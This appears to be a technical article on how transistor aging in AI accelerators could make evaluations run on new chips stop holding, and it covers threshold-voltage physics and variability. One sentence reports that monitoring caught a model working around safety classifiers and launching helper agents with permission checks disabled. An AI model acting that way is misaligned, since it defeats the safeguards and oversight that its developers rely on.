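# Transistor aging in AI accelerators and the validity of evaluations run on new chips

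## What an evaluation certifies and what the chip contributes

Transistor aging is the slow change in a transistor's electrical behaviour with use. Most of it comes from bias temperature instability, which occurs when voltage is applied to a warm transistor's gate, and hot-carrier aging, which is damage caused by energetic charge carriers, mainly while the transistor switches. Both raise the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor begins to conduct, which makes the transistor switch more slowly. The chips that run large AI models, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and purpose-built accelerators like Google's TPUs, contain billions of transistors and stay in service for years. Developers usually test a model around its release, often on new or nearly new hardware. If wear changed what the chips compute, a test result could stop being true of the system people are using,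 even if the model itself had not changed.

An evaluation here means any measurement of what a model can do or how it behaves, using, for example, exam questions, programming tasks, or attempts to get it to give harmful answers. To see how a chip could affect the result, we need to know roughly what the chip does while the model answers a question.

### From stored weights to a token

A neural network is a large collection of stored numbers, its weights, plus a recipe for combining them with an input. The combining goes in layers. Within a layer, each artificial neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight of its own, adds up the products, adds one more stored number (the bias) and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, write this as

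$$y = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b),$$

where x stands for the inputs, w for the weights, b for the bias and σ for the non-linear function. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so a whole network of n layers is the same formula nested inside itself n times. A wrong number in an early layer therefore goes into the arithmetic of every layer after it. Language models add other operations to this scheme, but most of their arithmetic still consists of multiplying and adding.

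The circuit that does this work is the multiply-accumulate unit, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. An accelerator has thousands of them side by side. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes how they are arranged in a TPU. The chip copies a block of weights from its large main memory into a small, fast one, and then into a grid of units, 128 by 128 in most versions. Each unit multiplies its weight by the number passing through, adds the sum from the unit above, and passes the new total to the unit below. When full, the grid multiplies an 8-by-128 block of inputs by a 128-by-128 block of weights every eight clock cycles, or 16,384 multiplications and as many additions per cycle. A TPU v5e, one of the smaller models, performs about 200 trillion arithmetic operations a second.

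A language model's last layer gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks one and appends it to the text, and the chips start again from the first layer. How To Scale Your Model calculates that, for a model with 200 billion weights split over 32 chips, it takes about 10 milliseconds per token just to read all the weights from main memory. A thousand-token answer takes a thousand passes through the whole model, and each pass uses the tokens that earlier passes produced.

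### The chain of gates and the next tick

A multiply-accumulate unit is made of logic gates, small circuits of a few transistors each that output a 0 or a 1 depending on the 0s and 1s at their inputs. ("Gate" also means the terminal that switches a single transistor on and off, and threshold voltage refers to that terminal.) A change at a logic gate's input takes a little time to reach its output. The chip keeps billions of these changes in step with a clock, a regular pulse that reaches every part of it, and registers, which are tiny stores between one stretch of logic and the next. At each tick, a register copies the value on its input wire, whether or not the logic feeding it has finished, and holds that value until the next tick.

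In an example with invented but plausible numbers, a chain of thirty gates connects two registers. Each gate takes 15 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), so a signal crosses the chain in 450. The clock ticks every 500 picoseconds, which leaves the path 50 picoseconds of slack. The critical path is the one with the least slack, meaning the slowest chain that must finish within one cycle. If wear slows every gate by 10 percent, the signal takes 495 picoseconds and the register stores the same bit as before. If wear slows every gate by 12 percent, the signal takes 504 picoseconds and arrives after the tick. The register then stores whatever was on the wire earlier, which is a timing error if it differs from the correct bit.

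How much a threshold shift slows a gate depends on the supply voltage. Sarmadi and colleagues use a simple model in which a transistor's delay is inversely proportional to its on-current, which grows with the supply voltage minus the threshold voltage. They put the threshold shift after about ten years at close to 50 millivolts. With a supply of 0.8 volts and a threshold of, for example, 0.3 volts, that shift reduces the difference from 0.50 to 0.45 volts and slows the transistor by about 11 percent, which would use up all the slack in the chain above. Real transistors follow the formula only loosely, so this calculation indicates the rough size of the effect but can't predict the slowdown in any particular product.

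Chip designers have dealt with this for decades by adding a guardband, extra time or voltage beyond what the fresh circuit needs, to cover aging, electrical noise and temperature. Sarmadi and colleagues point out that the guardband has a drawback. It slows the chip or raises its power use from the first day, when the transistors are new and don't need it, so there is a constant temptation to trim it.

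The effect of a wrong bit depends on where it occurs. Kundu, Basu and colleagues note in *Special Session* (2021) that error-correcting codes and spare cells generally repair faults in on-chip memories. The sums inside a multiply-accumulate unit usually have no such check, so a wrong sum can pass undetected into later calculations. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs in language-model training, defines it as faults that lead to incorrect computations without triggering any detectable error. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that the next step uses the corrupted value as if it were valid. Both papers concern training, where a wrong value can permanently alter the weights. When a finished model answers questions, its weights stay fixed, so the damage is limited to the text it is generating and whatever someone does with it.

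A wrong result also does not reveal its cause. Kundu and colleagues list aging as one of four hazards for accelerators, along with manufacturing differences between chips, dips in the supply voltage when many circuits switch at once, and stray radiation.

A chip's arithmetic could get worse with age in two ways. It could drift gradually, so that every product comes out slightly off, or it could produce an occasional wrong number among a great many exact ones. An occasional error can be large, since flipping a single bit in an eight-bit signed integer changes the value by 1 if the bit is the lowest and by 128 if it is the highest. Anyone could detect drift by running a few sums on an old chip and a new one and comparing the results. Detecting occasional errors takes either a long test or the particular inputs that trigger them. At 200 trillion operations a second, an error rate of one in a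 billion billion would produce a wrong number about every 80 minutes, so an hour-long evaluation might well contain none.

### What a score is a score of

A published evaluation result applies to the configuration that was tested. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share one set of weights, reports capability tests run on the final snapshot of the weights, at maximum thinking effort, with default sampling settings, and averaged over five trials. The score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, was 81.2 percent. This standard configuration does not specify the accelerator. The *System Card* does mention hardware where the testers knew it affected a score. Earlier versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, were sensitive to the processor and memory of the machine that ran the model's commands, which is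 separate from the chips that ran the model. The newest version allows more processing power and memory in some tasks.

The card reports both averages and rates of rare behavior. For example, Anthropic's internal monitoring detected the model working around safety classifiers, or launching helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. A few corrupted answers may barely change an average over thousands of tasks, but they can have a much larger relative effect on a rate below one in ten thousand.

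A model's weights and settings don't fully determine its score. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept the weights, settings and type of GPU constant and changed only the software that serves the model. One small reasoning model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 78.5 percent to 61.9 percent, and its vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points. That was the worst case. In five of the twenty pairings of model and benchmark, the spread was under half a point, and part of the variation came from default settings that a user can correct. Still, a score reported without the serving software is incomplete, and Pape and colleagues found in a survey of 35,000 machine-learning publications that researchers rarely report that software.

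Two healthy chips can produce different tokens from the same model and still give nearly the same scores. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports a rerun of one small model on a second type of healthy GPU, with the same server software and the same requests. The tokens differed in about 58 percent of the calls, but accuracy moved by at most 0.010 in any configuration, and all nine of the conclusions that the rerun rechecked held. An evaluation should therefore depend on chips giving similar scores, not identical tokens. Let S(c, t) be the score that a given model, with fixed software and settings, would get on chip c at age t. The evaluator measures S for a few chips at one time. Anyone who relies on the result assumes that S(c, t) stays close to the measured value for every deployed chip, at every age it reaches in service.

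The number of chips in service is large. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes serving Claude models to millions of users on three families of hardware (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) under "strict equivalence standards". It also mentions that each model is split over tens of chips or more. A replica is one running copy of a model on its own group of chips. Every chip in the group contributes to every token, so a single bad chip can spoil the whole replica's output.

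Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, an investment newsletter, that Google's cloud retired its last P100 GPUs nine years after that chip's launch, and Microsoft's cloud retired its V100s after eight. These figures are upper limits on how long any one chip worked, because an operator may have bought an individual card years after launch.

Engineers call the moment a chip enters service "time zero", so a time-zero evaluation is one run on new chips, regardless of the model's age. A developer who tests a new model on three-year-old GPUs is not running a time-zero evaluation, and a model released this week may run on old hardware from the start. The difficulty arises when a model is evaluated on new chips but deployed on worn ones.

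The evaluator also cannot allow for the wear in advance. Aging depends on how the owner uses the chip, so, as Kundu and colleagues write, it "cannot be accurately estimated at time 0". More careful testing of a new chip does not solve this, because the wear has not happened yet.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls a result projectible when there is warrant for extending it from observed cases to unobserved ones. Reynolds recommends recording each link in a chain of such extensions, because the system, the population or the conditions may change from one link to the next. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which uses automated driving as its example, similarly recommends asking of any score, "What claim does this measurement support, under which conditions, and with what assumptions?" One assumption behind a time-zero evaluation is that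 the hardware will keep computing the same function, closely enough, for as long as it is in service.

### Four questions

Whether that assumption is safe depends on a chain of events, and the evaluation survives if the chain breaks anywhere.

1. Does the threshold voltage shift, and how far, at the voltages, temperatures and workloads of a data centre?
2. Does the shift produce wrong results? Thresholds could rise on every chip in the world without one wrong bit, provided the slack lasted.
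3. Do wrong results change behaviour? A corrupted sum may disappear in a later layer, or it may change a token, and a changed token may alter only the wording. The GPU comparison above is a warning against assuming more: most calls differed and no conclusion did.
4. Would anyone notice? An operator who finds a bad chip quickly can remove it before it has answered many requests.

Anthropic's postmortem already provides some discouraging evidence on the last of these. The faults it describes came from software, not wear. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in a reply to an English prompt. Another sent requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour it affected 16 percent of the requests to one model. The company's evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting, in part because the model often recovers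 from isolated mistakes. A single slow chip in a large fleet would presumably cause a much smaller disturbance.

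## How gate stress and hot carriers raise the threshold voltage

In a modern transistor, current flows between two contacts, the source and the drain, through a thin piece of silicon called the channel. A few nanometres of oxide separate the channel from a metal electrode called the gate. This oxide should carry no current and hold no charge. A voltage on the gate draws charge carriers into the channel, and at the threshold voltage there are enough of them for the transistor to conduct. In an n-type transistor the carriers are electrons, and a positive gate voltage turns it on. In a p-type transistor they are holes (gaps left by missing electrons, which behave like positive charges), and the gate has to be negative relative to the source. Logic gates use the two types in pairs. A steady 0 at the input keeps the p-type transistor on, and a steady 1 keeps the n-type transistor on, so a logic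 gate holding its state always has a voltage across the oxide of one of the two.

Both kinds of wear leave electric charge in that oxide or at its boundary with the silicon. In a p-type transistor the charge is mostly positive and repels holes. In an n-type transistor it is mostly negative and repels electrons. Either way, it then takes a larger gate voltage to fill the channel. For N charges per unit area at the boundary, the threshold shift is

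$$\Delta V_{th} = \frac{qN}{C_{ox}},$$

where q is the charge of one electron and C_ox is the capacitance of the oxide per unit area. The number of charges involved is tiny. Vandemaele, Kaczer and colleagues, in *Simulation Comparison of Hot-Carrier Degradation in Nanowire, Nanosheet and Forksheet FETs*, model a transistor whose channel is a sheet of silicon 14.5 nanometres wide and 5 thick, with a gate 15 nanometres long. With their dimensions the formula gives roughly 8.5 millivolts per charge, so about six charges in a sheet would produce the 50 millivolts that Sarmadi and colleagues assume for ten years of use. With numbers that small, nominally identical transistors can't all age by the same amount.

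### Charge in the oxide

Every oxide layer has defects, such as a missing atom or a misplaced hydrogen atom, and these can trap charge carriers. Most traps that matter for aging are empty in an unstressed transistor, because a carrier would need extra energy to enter them. A gate voltage tilts the energy levels across the oxide until some traps have lower energy than the channel, and carriers then tunnel into them. Heat speeds this up because the atoms around a trap have to rearrange when the charge arrives.

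*Efficient Quantum-Mechanical Modeling of Nonradiative Charge Transfer Processes* (2026) simulates the process for a whole transistor, with traps that exchange charge with both the channel and the metal gate. As in the usual laboratory routine, the simulated experiment measures the threshold of the fresh transistor, holds a raised voltage on the gate for a set time (100 seconds in one case), then lowers the voltage and measures the threshold repeatedly as it falls back.

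The boundary between silicon and oxide is a second source of charge. Some silicon atoms there have a spare bond, which manufacturers cap with hydrogen. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of design techniques for reliable chips, describes how holes at the surface of a p-type transistor interact with these silicon-hydrogen bonds and create interface traps. These traps are bonds that have lost their hydrogen and can hold charge. Engineers call the resulting wear negative bias temperature instability, after the sign of the gate voltage. Positive bias temperature instability affects n-type transistors and comes from electrons caught in traps already in the oxide.

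Negative BTI is a bigger concern than positive BTI in current designs. In *A Review of Reliability in Gate-All-Around Nanosheet Devices*, Wang (2024) rates positive BTI as a low risk in both FinFETs and nanosheet transistors. In a FinFET, the mainstream design for several chip generations, the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. In its successor, the nanosheet transistor, the channel is a stack of horizontal sheets and the gate surrounds each one. Both have thin channels, which reduce the electric field across the oxide.

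When the gate voltage goes away, carriers leave the traps and the threshold moves part of the way back. Grasser, Rott and colleagues (2014), in *NBTI in Nanoscale MOSFETs*, describe each trap with two numbers, the average time it takes to capture a charge (τ_c) and the average time it takes to emit one (τ_e). After a stress of length t_s and a recovery of length t_r, the probability that the trap still holds a charge is

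$$f = \left(1 - e^{-t_s/\tau_c}\right) e^{-t_r/\tau_e}.$$

The total threshold shift is the sum, over all traps, of the shift each trap causes times the probability that it is filled. A fast trap, with a capture time of 1 millisecond and an emission time of 10 milliseconds, fills almost immediately and is almost certainly empty a tenth of a second after the stress ends. A slow trap might take a month to fill and several years to empty. It contributes almost nothing in a short test, but once it has filled, its shift is effectively permanent.

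Real transistors contain traps across this whole range, so recovery has no natural end point. Grasser and colleagues found that recovery is, on average, roughly logarithmic, so about as much of the shift disappears between 1 and 10 seconds as between 10 and 100. They called whatever remained after 1,000 seconds the "permanent" component. An engineer who takes a worn chip out of a server and measures it the next day will therefore find less wear than the chip had under load.

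Recovery also makes wear depend on the duty factor, the share of time a transistor spends under gate stress. Singh, Kalra and Mahur (2024), in *Evaluating NBTI and HCI Effects on Device Reliability for High-Performance Applications*, simulated a 22-nanometre technology and found larger threshold-voltage shifts at higher duty factors. At a given duty factor, the shift shrank as the voltage's frequency rose from 0.1 hertz to 1 kilohertz. An accelerator's clock runs about a million times faster than 1 kilohertz, so the simulation supports the direction of these effects but provides little evidence of their size in an AI chip.

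### Two explanations for the slow part

Researchers have long disagreed about which step controls the speed of negative BTI. Most models on both sides include holes trapped in the oxide and hydrogen lost from the interface. In the reaction-diffusion account, the diffusion of hydrogen away from the broken bonds limits the speed.

That idea was attractive because it predicts that the number of broken bonds grows as a power of time, with an exponent close to the one experiments often give. Let N be the number of broken bonds and H the concentration of hydrogen atoms next to them. Bonds break and re-form almost equally often, which keeps the product of N and H roughly constant, so H is proportional to 1/N. The atoms pair up into hydrogen molecules, whose concentration is proportional to H², or 1/N². These molecules spread into a layer whose depth grows as √t, and this layer holds all the hydrogen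 released by the N bonds. N is therefore proportional to √t/N², so N³ grows as √t and N grows as t^(1/6).

Alam, Kufluoglu and colleagues, in *A comprehensive model for PMOS NBTI degradation*, identified seven experimental features of negative BTI that seem to contradict one another, and argued that a reformulated reaction-diffusion model reconciles them. But by 2009, a growing number of researchers doubted the reaction-diffusion theory that had dominated the field, according to a review by Grasser, Goes and Kaczer, *Critical Modeling Issues in Negative Bias Temperature Instability*.

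The rival account holds that the reactions themselves are the limiting step. Traps charge and discharge, and bonds break and heal, at rates that vary enormously from one defect to the next. In a large transistor the two accounts are hard to tell apart because the effects of thousands of defects average out. Grasser and colleagues used transistors so small that each discharging defect shows up as a separate step in the threshold voltage. They stressed each transistor for between 10 microseconds and 1,000 seconds, let it recover for 1,000 seconds, and repeated this cycle 100 times for each stress time. One such experiment took about 12 days, and they ran about twenty on four transistors.

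Each transistor had a small set of identifiable defects, and each defect discharged around its own characteristic time, which changed with temperature but not with the length of the stress. One transistor hardly recovered between 10 and 1,000 seconds, while another recovered strongly in the same period. If diffusion had controlled recovery, about 300 equivalent bonds should have contributed to it in each transistor, and the steps should have come later after longer stress. Fitting the reaction-diffusion model to the stress data also required hydrogen to diffuse more than a micrometre into a gate only 150 nanometres thick.

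Mahapatra, Goel and colleagues defend reaction-diffusion in *A Comparative Study of Different Physics-Based NBTI Models*. They argue that hole trapping in existing defects can't be the whole explanation, because experiments directly detect new interface traps after stress. Models with only interface traps can't reproduce very fast measurements, so they add separate contributions from hole trapping and interface traps, using reaction-diffusion for the latter. Xue, Ren and Wu also model oxide traps and interface traps separately in 7-nanometre FinFETs, with atomic hydrogen from the substrate or the gate taking part in the reactions.

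The single-defect experiments are strong evidence against the simple version of reaction-diffusion, in which every bond behaves alike. They are weaker evidence about wear over several years, because the longest stress lasted under 17 minutes and the transistors had an older, flat design with a thicker oxide. The disagreement matters more for the spread between transistors than for the average shift. Both accounts can produce an average shift that rises steeply and then flattens, but the simple diffusion model can't explain the spread, which the other account predicts.

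### Damage from fast carriers

Hot-carrier aging requires both a current through the transistor and a voltage between its source and drain. While a logic gate holds its state, the transistor that is on has almost no voltage between source and drain, and the one that is off carries almost no current. When the logic gate switches, the current and voltage are both large for an instant, and the electric field along the channel accelerates carriers toward the drain. A carrier is "hot" when it has much more energy than the surrounding silicon would give it.

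Most of the damage consists of broken silicon-hydrogen bonds, the same bonds that negative BTI breaks, and it is typically concentrated near the drain. Vandemaele and colleagues model two ways to break such a bond, which takes about 2.6 electronvolts in their model (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt). A single very energetic carrier can break the bond in one collision, or several weaker carriers can make it vibrate harder until it breaks. In the second case, the bond's energy rises in steps of 0.25 electronvolts, and the collisions must come in quick succession because the vibration dies away in about 1.5 nanoseconds. At a supply of 0.8 volts, the field gives an electron at most about 0.8 electronvolts, which helps to explain why the second route has become important in recent technologies.

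Even repeated hits may not be enough to break an ordinary bond. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Hot Carrier Reliability in FinFET Technology from Trap-based Approach*, simulated the atoms directly and found that injecting three electrons gave the bond only 0.018 electronvolts. If a second hydrogen atom was close by, attached to a neighbouring oxygen atom, the two could leave together as a hydrogen molecule, and the barrier fell to 1.17 electronvolts. If this is right, hot carriers mostly do damage where two hydrogen atoms happen to be close enough to leave together.

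Hot-carrier stress also creates charged traps inside the oxide. Wang and colleagues identified two types in FinFETs and found that oxide traps contribute a growing share of the damage as stress continues. Unlike the traps behind BTI, these hardly recover, and broken bonds don't recover readily either. Vandemaele and colleagues describe hot-carrier damage as quasi-permanent at room temperature, although high temperatures can reverse some of it. An idle period therefore reverses much less of the damage from hot carriers than of the damage from BTI.

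The two mechanisms overlap in practice. Zhou (2025) reports in *An Overview of Hot Carrier Degradation on Gate-All-Around Nanosheet Transistors* that BTI dominates when the gate voltage is high and the drain voltage is very low, and hot carriers dominate in the opposite case. In technologies of 20 nanometres and below, the worst hot-carrier damage occurs when both voltages are high. A switched-off transistor can also wear if the drain voltage is high, and Wang and colleagues report that this wear becomes more severe as transistors shrink.

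### The compact law

Circuit designers can't simulate every trap in a chip with billions of transistors. They commonly use a formula with a few fitted constants:

$$\Delta V_{th} = A\, e^{-E_a/kT}\, V^m\, t^n.$$

Here V is the stress voltage, T the absolute temperature, t the time under stress, k Boltzmann's constant and A a constant for the manufacturing process. The activation energy, E_a, sets how strongly heat speeds up the wear, m sets how strongly voltage speeds it up, and n sets how the shift grows with time. Versions of the law differ, and Singh and colleagues, for example, use the gate voltage minus the threshold voltage in place of V.

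Wang's review of nanosheet transistors collects values from several experiments:

| Mechanism | m | n | E_a (electronvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative BTI, p-type | 4.4–5.5 | about 0.25 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Positive BTI, n-type | 7.4–10.2 | about 0.20 | 0.105 |
| Hot carriers, n-type | 10.3–13.2 | 0.25–0.4 | 0.07 |
| Hot carriers, p-type | 8.8–11.6 | not given | 0.17 |

The table's hot-carrier values are based on the loss of current through the transistor, which reflects other damage as well as the threshold shift. Raising the voltage by 10 percent increases the negative BTI shift by about 70 percent (with m = 5.5) and roughly triples hot-carrier damage in n-type transistors. Raising the temperature from 75 to 95 °C has a smaller effect, adding nearly 40 percent to the negative BTI shift (with E_a = 0.18) and about 14 percent to n-type hot-carrier damage.

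The exponent n determines how early the threshold shift happens. If voltage, temperature and workload stay constant, the fraction of the ten-year shift present at time t is (t / 10 years)^n. For n = 1/6, the value from the diffusion argument, half of the shift is present after (1/2)⁶, or 1/64, of the ten years, which is about 57 days. For n = 1/2, half is present after a quarter of the time, or 2.5 years. The next table gives the fraction at other times.

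| Time in service | n = 1/6 | n = 1/4 | n = 0.4 | n = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 25% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| 1 month | 45% | 30% | 15% | 9% |
| 1 year | 68% | 56% | 40% | 32% |
| 3 years | 82% | 74% | 62% | 55% |

Much of the BTI shift therefore comes early, while hot-carrier damage accumulates more evenly. A test on nearly new hardware thus misses a larger share of the hot-carrier shift. Suppose a developer evaluates a model on chips that have run under full load for a month. Those chips already have almost half of their ten-year BTI shift (n = 1/6), but more than 90 percent of the hot-carrier shift (n = 1/2) is still to come.

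The contrast is probably smaller in real transistors than with these two round exponents. With Wang's exponent of 0.25 for negative BTI, half of the ten-year shift takes about seven and a half months. With exponents of 0.25 to 0.4 for hot carriers, half of the shift takes between seven and a half months and a little under two years. A heavier workload or a higher supply voltage later in the chip's life would also move more of the wear to later years.

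### Heat inside the transistor

The temperature in the compact law is that of the channel, which can be much hotter than the surrounding chip. Current heats the channel, and in a nanosheet transistor the heat escapes slowly because the oxide around each sheet conducts heat poorly and the sheets have no direct connection to the silicon below. Zhou cites simulations in which the channel warms by 100 degrees or more once it is shorter than 10 nanometres. Wider sheets and taller stacks get even hotter. With Wang's activation energies, warming from 25 to 125 °C would roughly double hot-carrier damage in n-type transistors and increase negative BTI almost sixfold.

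Li, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction of Negative Bias Instability and Self-Heating Effect on Threshold Voltage*, simulated negative BTI and self-heating together in nanosheet transistors. Self-heating worsened negative BTI, which in turn reduced the self-heating, presumably because a transistor with a higher threshold carries less current. The interaction is therefore partly self-limiting.

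In a working chip, this heating depends on how fast the transistors switch. In the FinFET model of Wang and colleagues, stress that alternates a million times a second causes nearly as much self-heating as constant stress. At a billion times a second, which is near the clock rate of an AI accelerator, self-heating is negligible. Constant-voltage laboratory tests can therefore heat the channel much more than normal operation does, although the accelerator's overall heat still reaches every transistor.

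### From minutes of stress to years of service

Engineers can't test a new transistor for ten years before selling it, so they raise the voltage and often the temperature, measure the damage over a short period, fit the constants in the compact law, and calculate when the shift would reach a set limit under normal conditions. For example, *Stacked Nanosheet Gate-All-Around Morphotropic Phase Boundary Field-Effect Transistors* reports stress tests of an experimental nanosheet design at 60, 90 and 120 °C, defines failure as a shift of 30 millivolts, and concludes that both n-type and p-type devices would last ten years at a supply of 0.6 volts.

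Published measurements on the transistors closest to those in commercial chips tend to be comparisons, and few give absolute shifts in millivolts. Wang reports that after 1,000 seconds at −1.2 volts, negative BTI was more than 1.5 times worse in nanosheets cut along one crystal direction than in those cut along another. The difference remained after 1,000 seconds of recovery. Thinner sheets also wear faster. After 1,000 seconds with 1.1 volts on the drain and about as much on the gate, n-type sheets 4 nanometres thick had about 1.7 times the hot-carrier damage of sheets 6 nanometres thick.

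Moving from FinFETs to nanosheets has not made either mechanism clearly worse. Wang cites a 2023 comparison by Kim and colleagues in which negative BTI was about 20 percent lower in a 3-nanometre nanosheet technology than in 4- and 8-nanometre FinFETs. After a correction for self-heating, hot-carrier damage in the nanosheets was similar to that in the 4-nanometre FinFETs. *Hot Carrier Degradation and Performance Boost on Si Channel nFET* (2025) reports that IBM's very short nanosheet transistors also had robust end-of-life reliability after such a correction.

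The manufacturing process can substantially change how much the threshold voltage rises. *Novel Low Temperature SiO2 Formation Process by Oxygen and Hydrogen Radicals* (2025), from the Belgian chip research institute imec, describes an oxide grown at 450 °C that has few defects and outperforms conventional oxides, including one grown at 900 °C. A figure for one manufacturer's process may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

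Absolute figures for the threshold-voltage shift after ten years are often assumptions. Mohamed and Amrouch, in *Accelerating Reliability Analysis for Aging and Self-heating using Machine Learning*, use a shift of 50 millivolts, taken from earlier work, to represent ten years in an intense operating environment. They also predict shifts for individual transistors in a simulated 32-bit multiply-accumulate unit by running physical models over a short period and extending the results to ten years along the curve for constant stress.

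Small errors in the constants produce large errors when extrapolated this far. Two stresses cause the same shift when V^m t^n is the same for both, so lowering the voltage from V₁ to V₂ multiplies the time needed by (V₁/V₂)^(m/n). With m = 5.5 and n = 0.25, 1,000 seconds at 1.2 volts causes the same shift as about a year at 0.75 volts and the same temperature. If m is actually 5.0, the equivalent time is only 140 days. The extrapolation is also sensitive to n. Extending a 1,000-second measurement to ten years gives a shift almost twice as large with n = 0.25 as with n = 0.20.

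Recovery makes the exponent n hard to measure. Fast traps start to empty as soon as the stress stops, so the measured value depends on how quickly the instrument responds. Grasser and colleagues obtained their exponent of 1/6 with a delay of 100 microseconds.

The formula itself may also be wrong at long times. Wang and colleagues found that several hot-carrier models fit short tests well but then diverge widely. For example, if a power law with n = 0.2 and a logarithmic curve (the form Wang and colleagues use for oxide traps) are made to agree at 100 and 10,000 seconds, they differ by no more than about 10 percent between those times, which measurement noise could easily hide. At ten years, the power law predicts more than three times as much damage as the logarithmic curve.

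High-voltage stress can also involve defects that matter little in normal use. In one of Grasser and colleagues' transistors, a stress of 2.3 volts produced steady recovery over the whole measurement, while the normal 1.5 volts produced a different pattern with far fewer traps. Some p-type nanosheets don't follow a power law at low stress voltages. According to Wang, electron trapping first increases their current, and then other damage reduces it. Projections of hot-carrier damage also need a correction of 10 to 35 percent for self-heating, and Zhou considers how to make that correction an open problem.

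Longer tests under realistic conditions are the best check on these estimates. Xue and colleagues compared their FinFET model with long-term measurements under various working conditions and report that its predictions held. Without such a check, a ten-year figure such as 50 millivolts could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

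## Why chips and circuits age unequally

A ten-year shift of 50 millivolts is an average over many transistors. Wrong results come from the slowest paths on a chip, which depend on how much individual transistors differ from the average. Some transistors were slow when new. Others trap more charge than their neighbours under the same stress, or sit in a hotter or busier part of the chip.

### Differences between new transistors

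Two transistors with the same design on the same chip never have exactly the same threshold voltage. Dopants, the impurity atoms that manufacturers add to silicon to control its conductivity, land at random, and a channel a few tens of nanometres long holds so few that a difference of one atom can shift the threshold. The threshold also depends on the metal gate's work function, the energy needed to pull an electron out of the metal. The gate consists of small crystal grains, and the work function varies with the orientation of each grain. The edges of the printed shapes are slightly rough, so transistor widths and lengths vary too. In FinFETs and nanosheet transistors, whose channels are nearly undoped, this time-zero variability comes mainly from the grains and the dimensions.

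In a large transistor these accidents mostly cancel out. In a small one they don't, and the standard deviation of the initial threshold voltage is roughly

$$\sigma_{V_{th0}} = \frac{A_{Vth}}{\sqrt{\text{channel area}}},$$

where A_Vth is a constant for the manufacturing process. Halving both the length and the width of a transistor therefore doubles the mismatch. Kaczer, Franco and colleagues (2016), in *The defect-centric perspective of device and circuit reliability*, add that rough edges make the smallest transistors depart from this rule. It also covers only the random part. The oxide may be slightly thicker on one side of a silicon wafer than on the other, which shifts whole chips together. To separate the two, engineers measure pairs of adjacent transistors and subtract one from the other, so that anything the neighbours share cancels.

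Manufacturers can measure time-zero variability by testing each finished chip, and they sort the chips by the results, a process called binning. They sell the fast chips at a higher clock speed and the slow ones at a lower speed, and discard the rest.

### Randomness in the wear itself

Binning can't sort chips by how they will age, because an empty trap has no electrical effect. Two transistors that look identical when new may hold different numbers of traps, in different places, and behave differently once the traps fill.

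The defect-centric model describes this with two assumptions. The number of filled traps varies from one transistor to the next according to a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent rare events. The shift that each trap causes follows an exponential distribution with mean s, because a trap above a spot where much of the current flows does more harm than one off to the side. If a transistor has N filled traps on average, the mean shift is Ns. The average square of an exponentially distributed step is 2s², so the variance of the total is N × 2s², which equals 2s times the mean shift. The standard deviation is therefore

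$$\sigma_{\Delta V_{th}} = \sqrt{2\, s\, \langle \Delta V_{th} \rangle}.$$

If s is 2 millivolts and the mean shift is 50 millivolts, the average transistor has 25 filled traps and the standard deviation of the shift is √200, or about 14 millivolts. About two thirds of the transistors would shift between 36 and 64 millivolts after identical stress. A step of 2 millivolts is realistic. Kaczer and colleagues built a test chip with 54,432 transistors in a 28-nanometre technology and found average steps from 0.7 to 3.2 millivolts for p-type transistors of six sizes.

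Smaller transistors age more unequally because they have fewer traps and each filled trap causes a larger voltage step. In the single silicon sheet from the previous section, one charge causes a step of roughly 8.5 millivolts. Across many such sheets, the voltage shift would have a standard deviation of 29 millivolts around the same mean, and about one sheet in 360 would have no filled traps. A real nanosheet transistor stacks several sheets, which makes the steps smaller.

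Measurements support the model's general shape. Kaczer and colleagues describe a population of about 400 small transistors that underwent the same BTI stress. The threshold voltage barely shifted in some and shifted by about 100 millivolts in others. They also compared the spread that aging adds, at a mean shift of 50 millivolts, with the spread before aging in more than a dozen manufacturing processes. In some processes the two were almost equal.

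If the two kinds of variation are independent, their variances add, so a time-zero spread of 20 millivolts and an aging spread of 14 millivolts give a total of about 24. It is less clear whether they are independent. Kaczer and colleagues point out that a transistor with a high initial threshold may age less, because its oxide sees a weaker field and its channel heats up less. Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Building Reliable Arithmetic Multipliers Under NBTI Aging and Process Variations*, suggest that such transistors may instead degrade faster. The first view has the better physical argument at a fixed supply voltage, and if it is correct, aging narrows some of the initial differences.

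Researchers also disagree about the shape of the distribution. According to *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, the group at imec uses the exponential-Poisson model above, while others have fitted FinFET data with a normal distribution. The choice of model hardly affects predictions for a typical transistor, but it greatly affects those for the worst ones. In the example with s = 2, a normal distribution puts about one transistor in 30,000 above 107 millivolts (four standard deviations over the mean), while the exponential-Poisson model puts about one in 2,000 there.

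Less is known about the spread of hot-carrier damage, which tests on nearly new chips mostly miss. *Origins and Implications of Increased Channel Hot Carrier Variability in nFinFETs* (Kaczer, Franco and colleagues, 2015) reports a wider spread in n-type FinFETs after hot-carrier stress than after BTI stress with the same mean shift. In longer transistors, the spread was wider because the damage sits in a small region near the drain, so fewer defects contribute to it. In shorter ones, it was wider because new defects formed right at the boundary with the silicon, where each charge has a larger effect. The paper rules out differences in electrical resistance and stress current as the main explanation.

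### From transistors to paths

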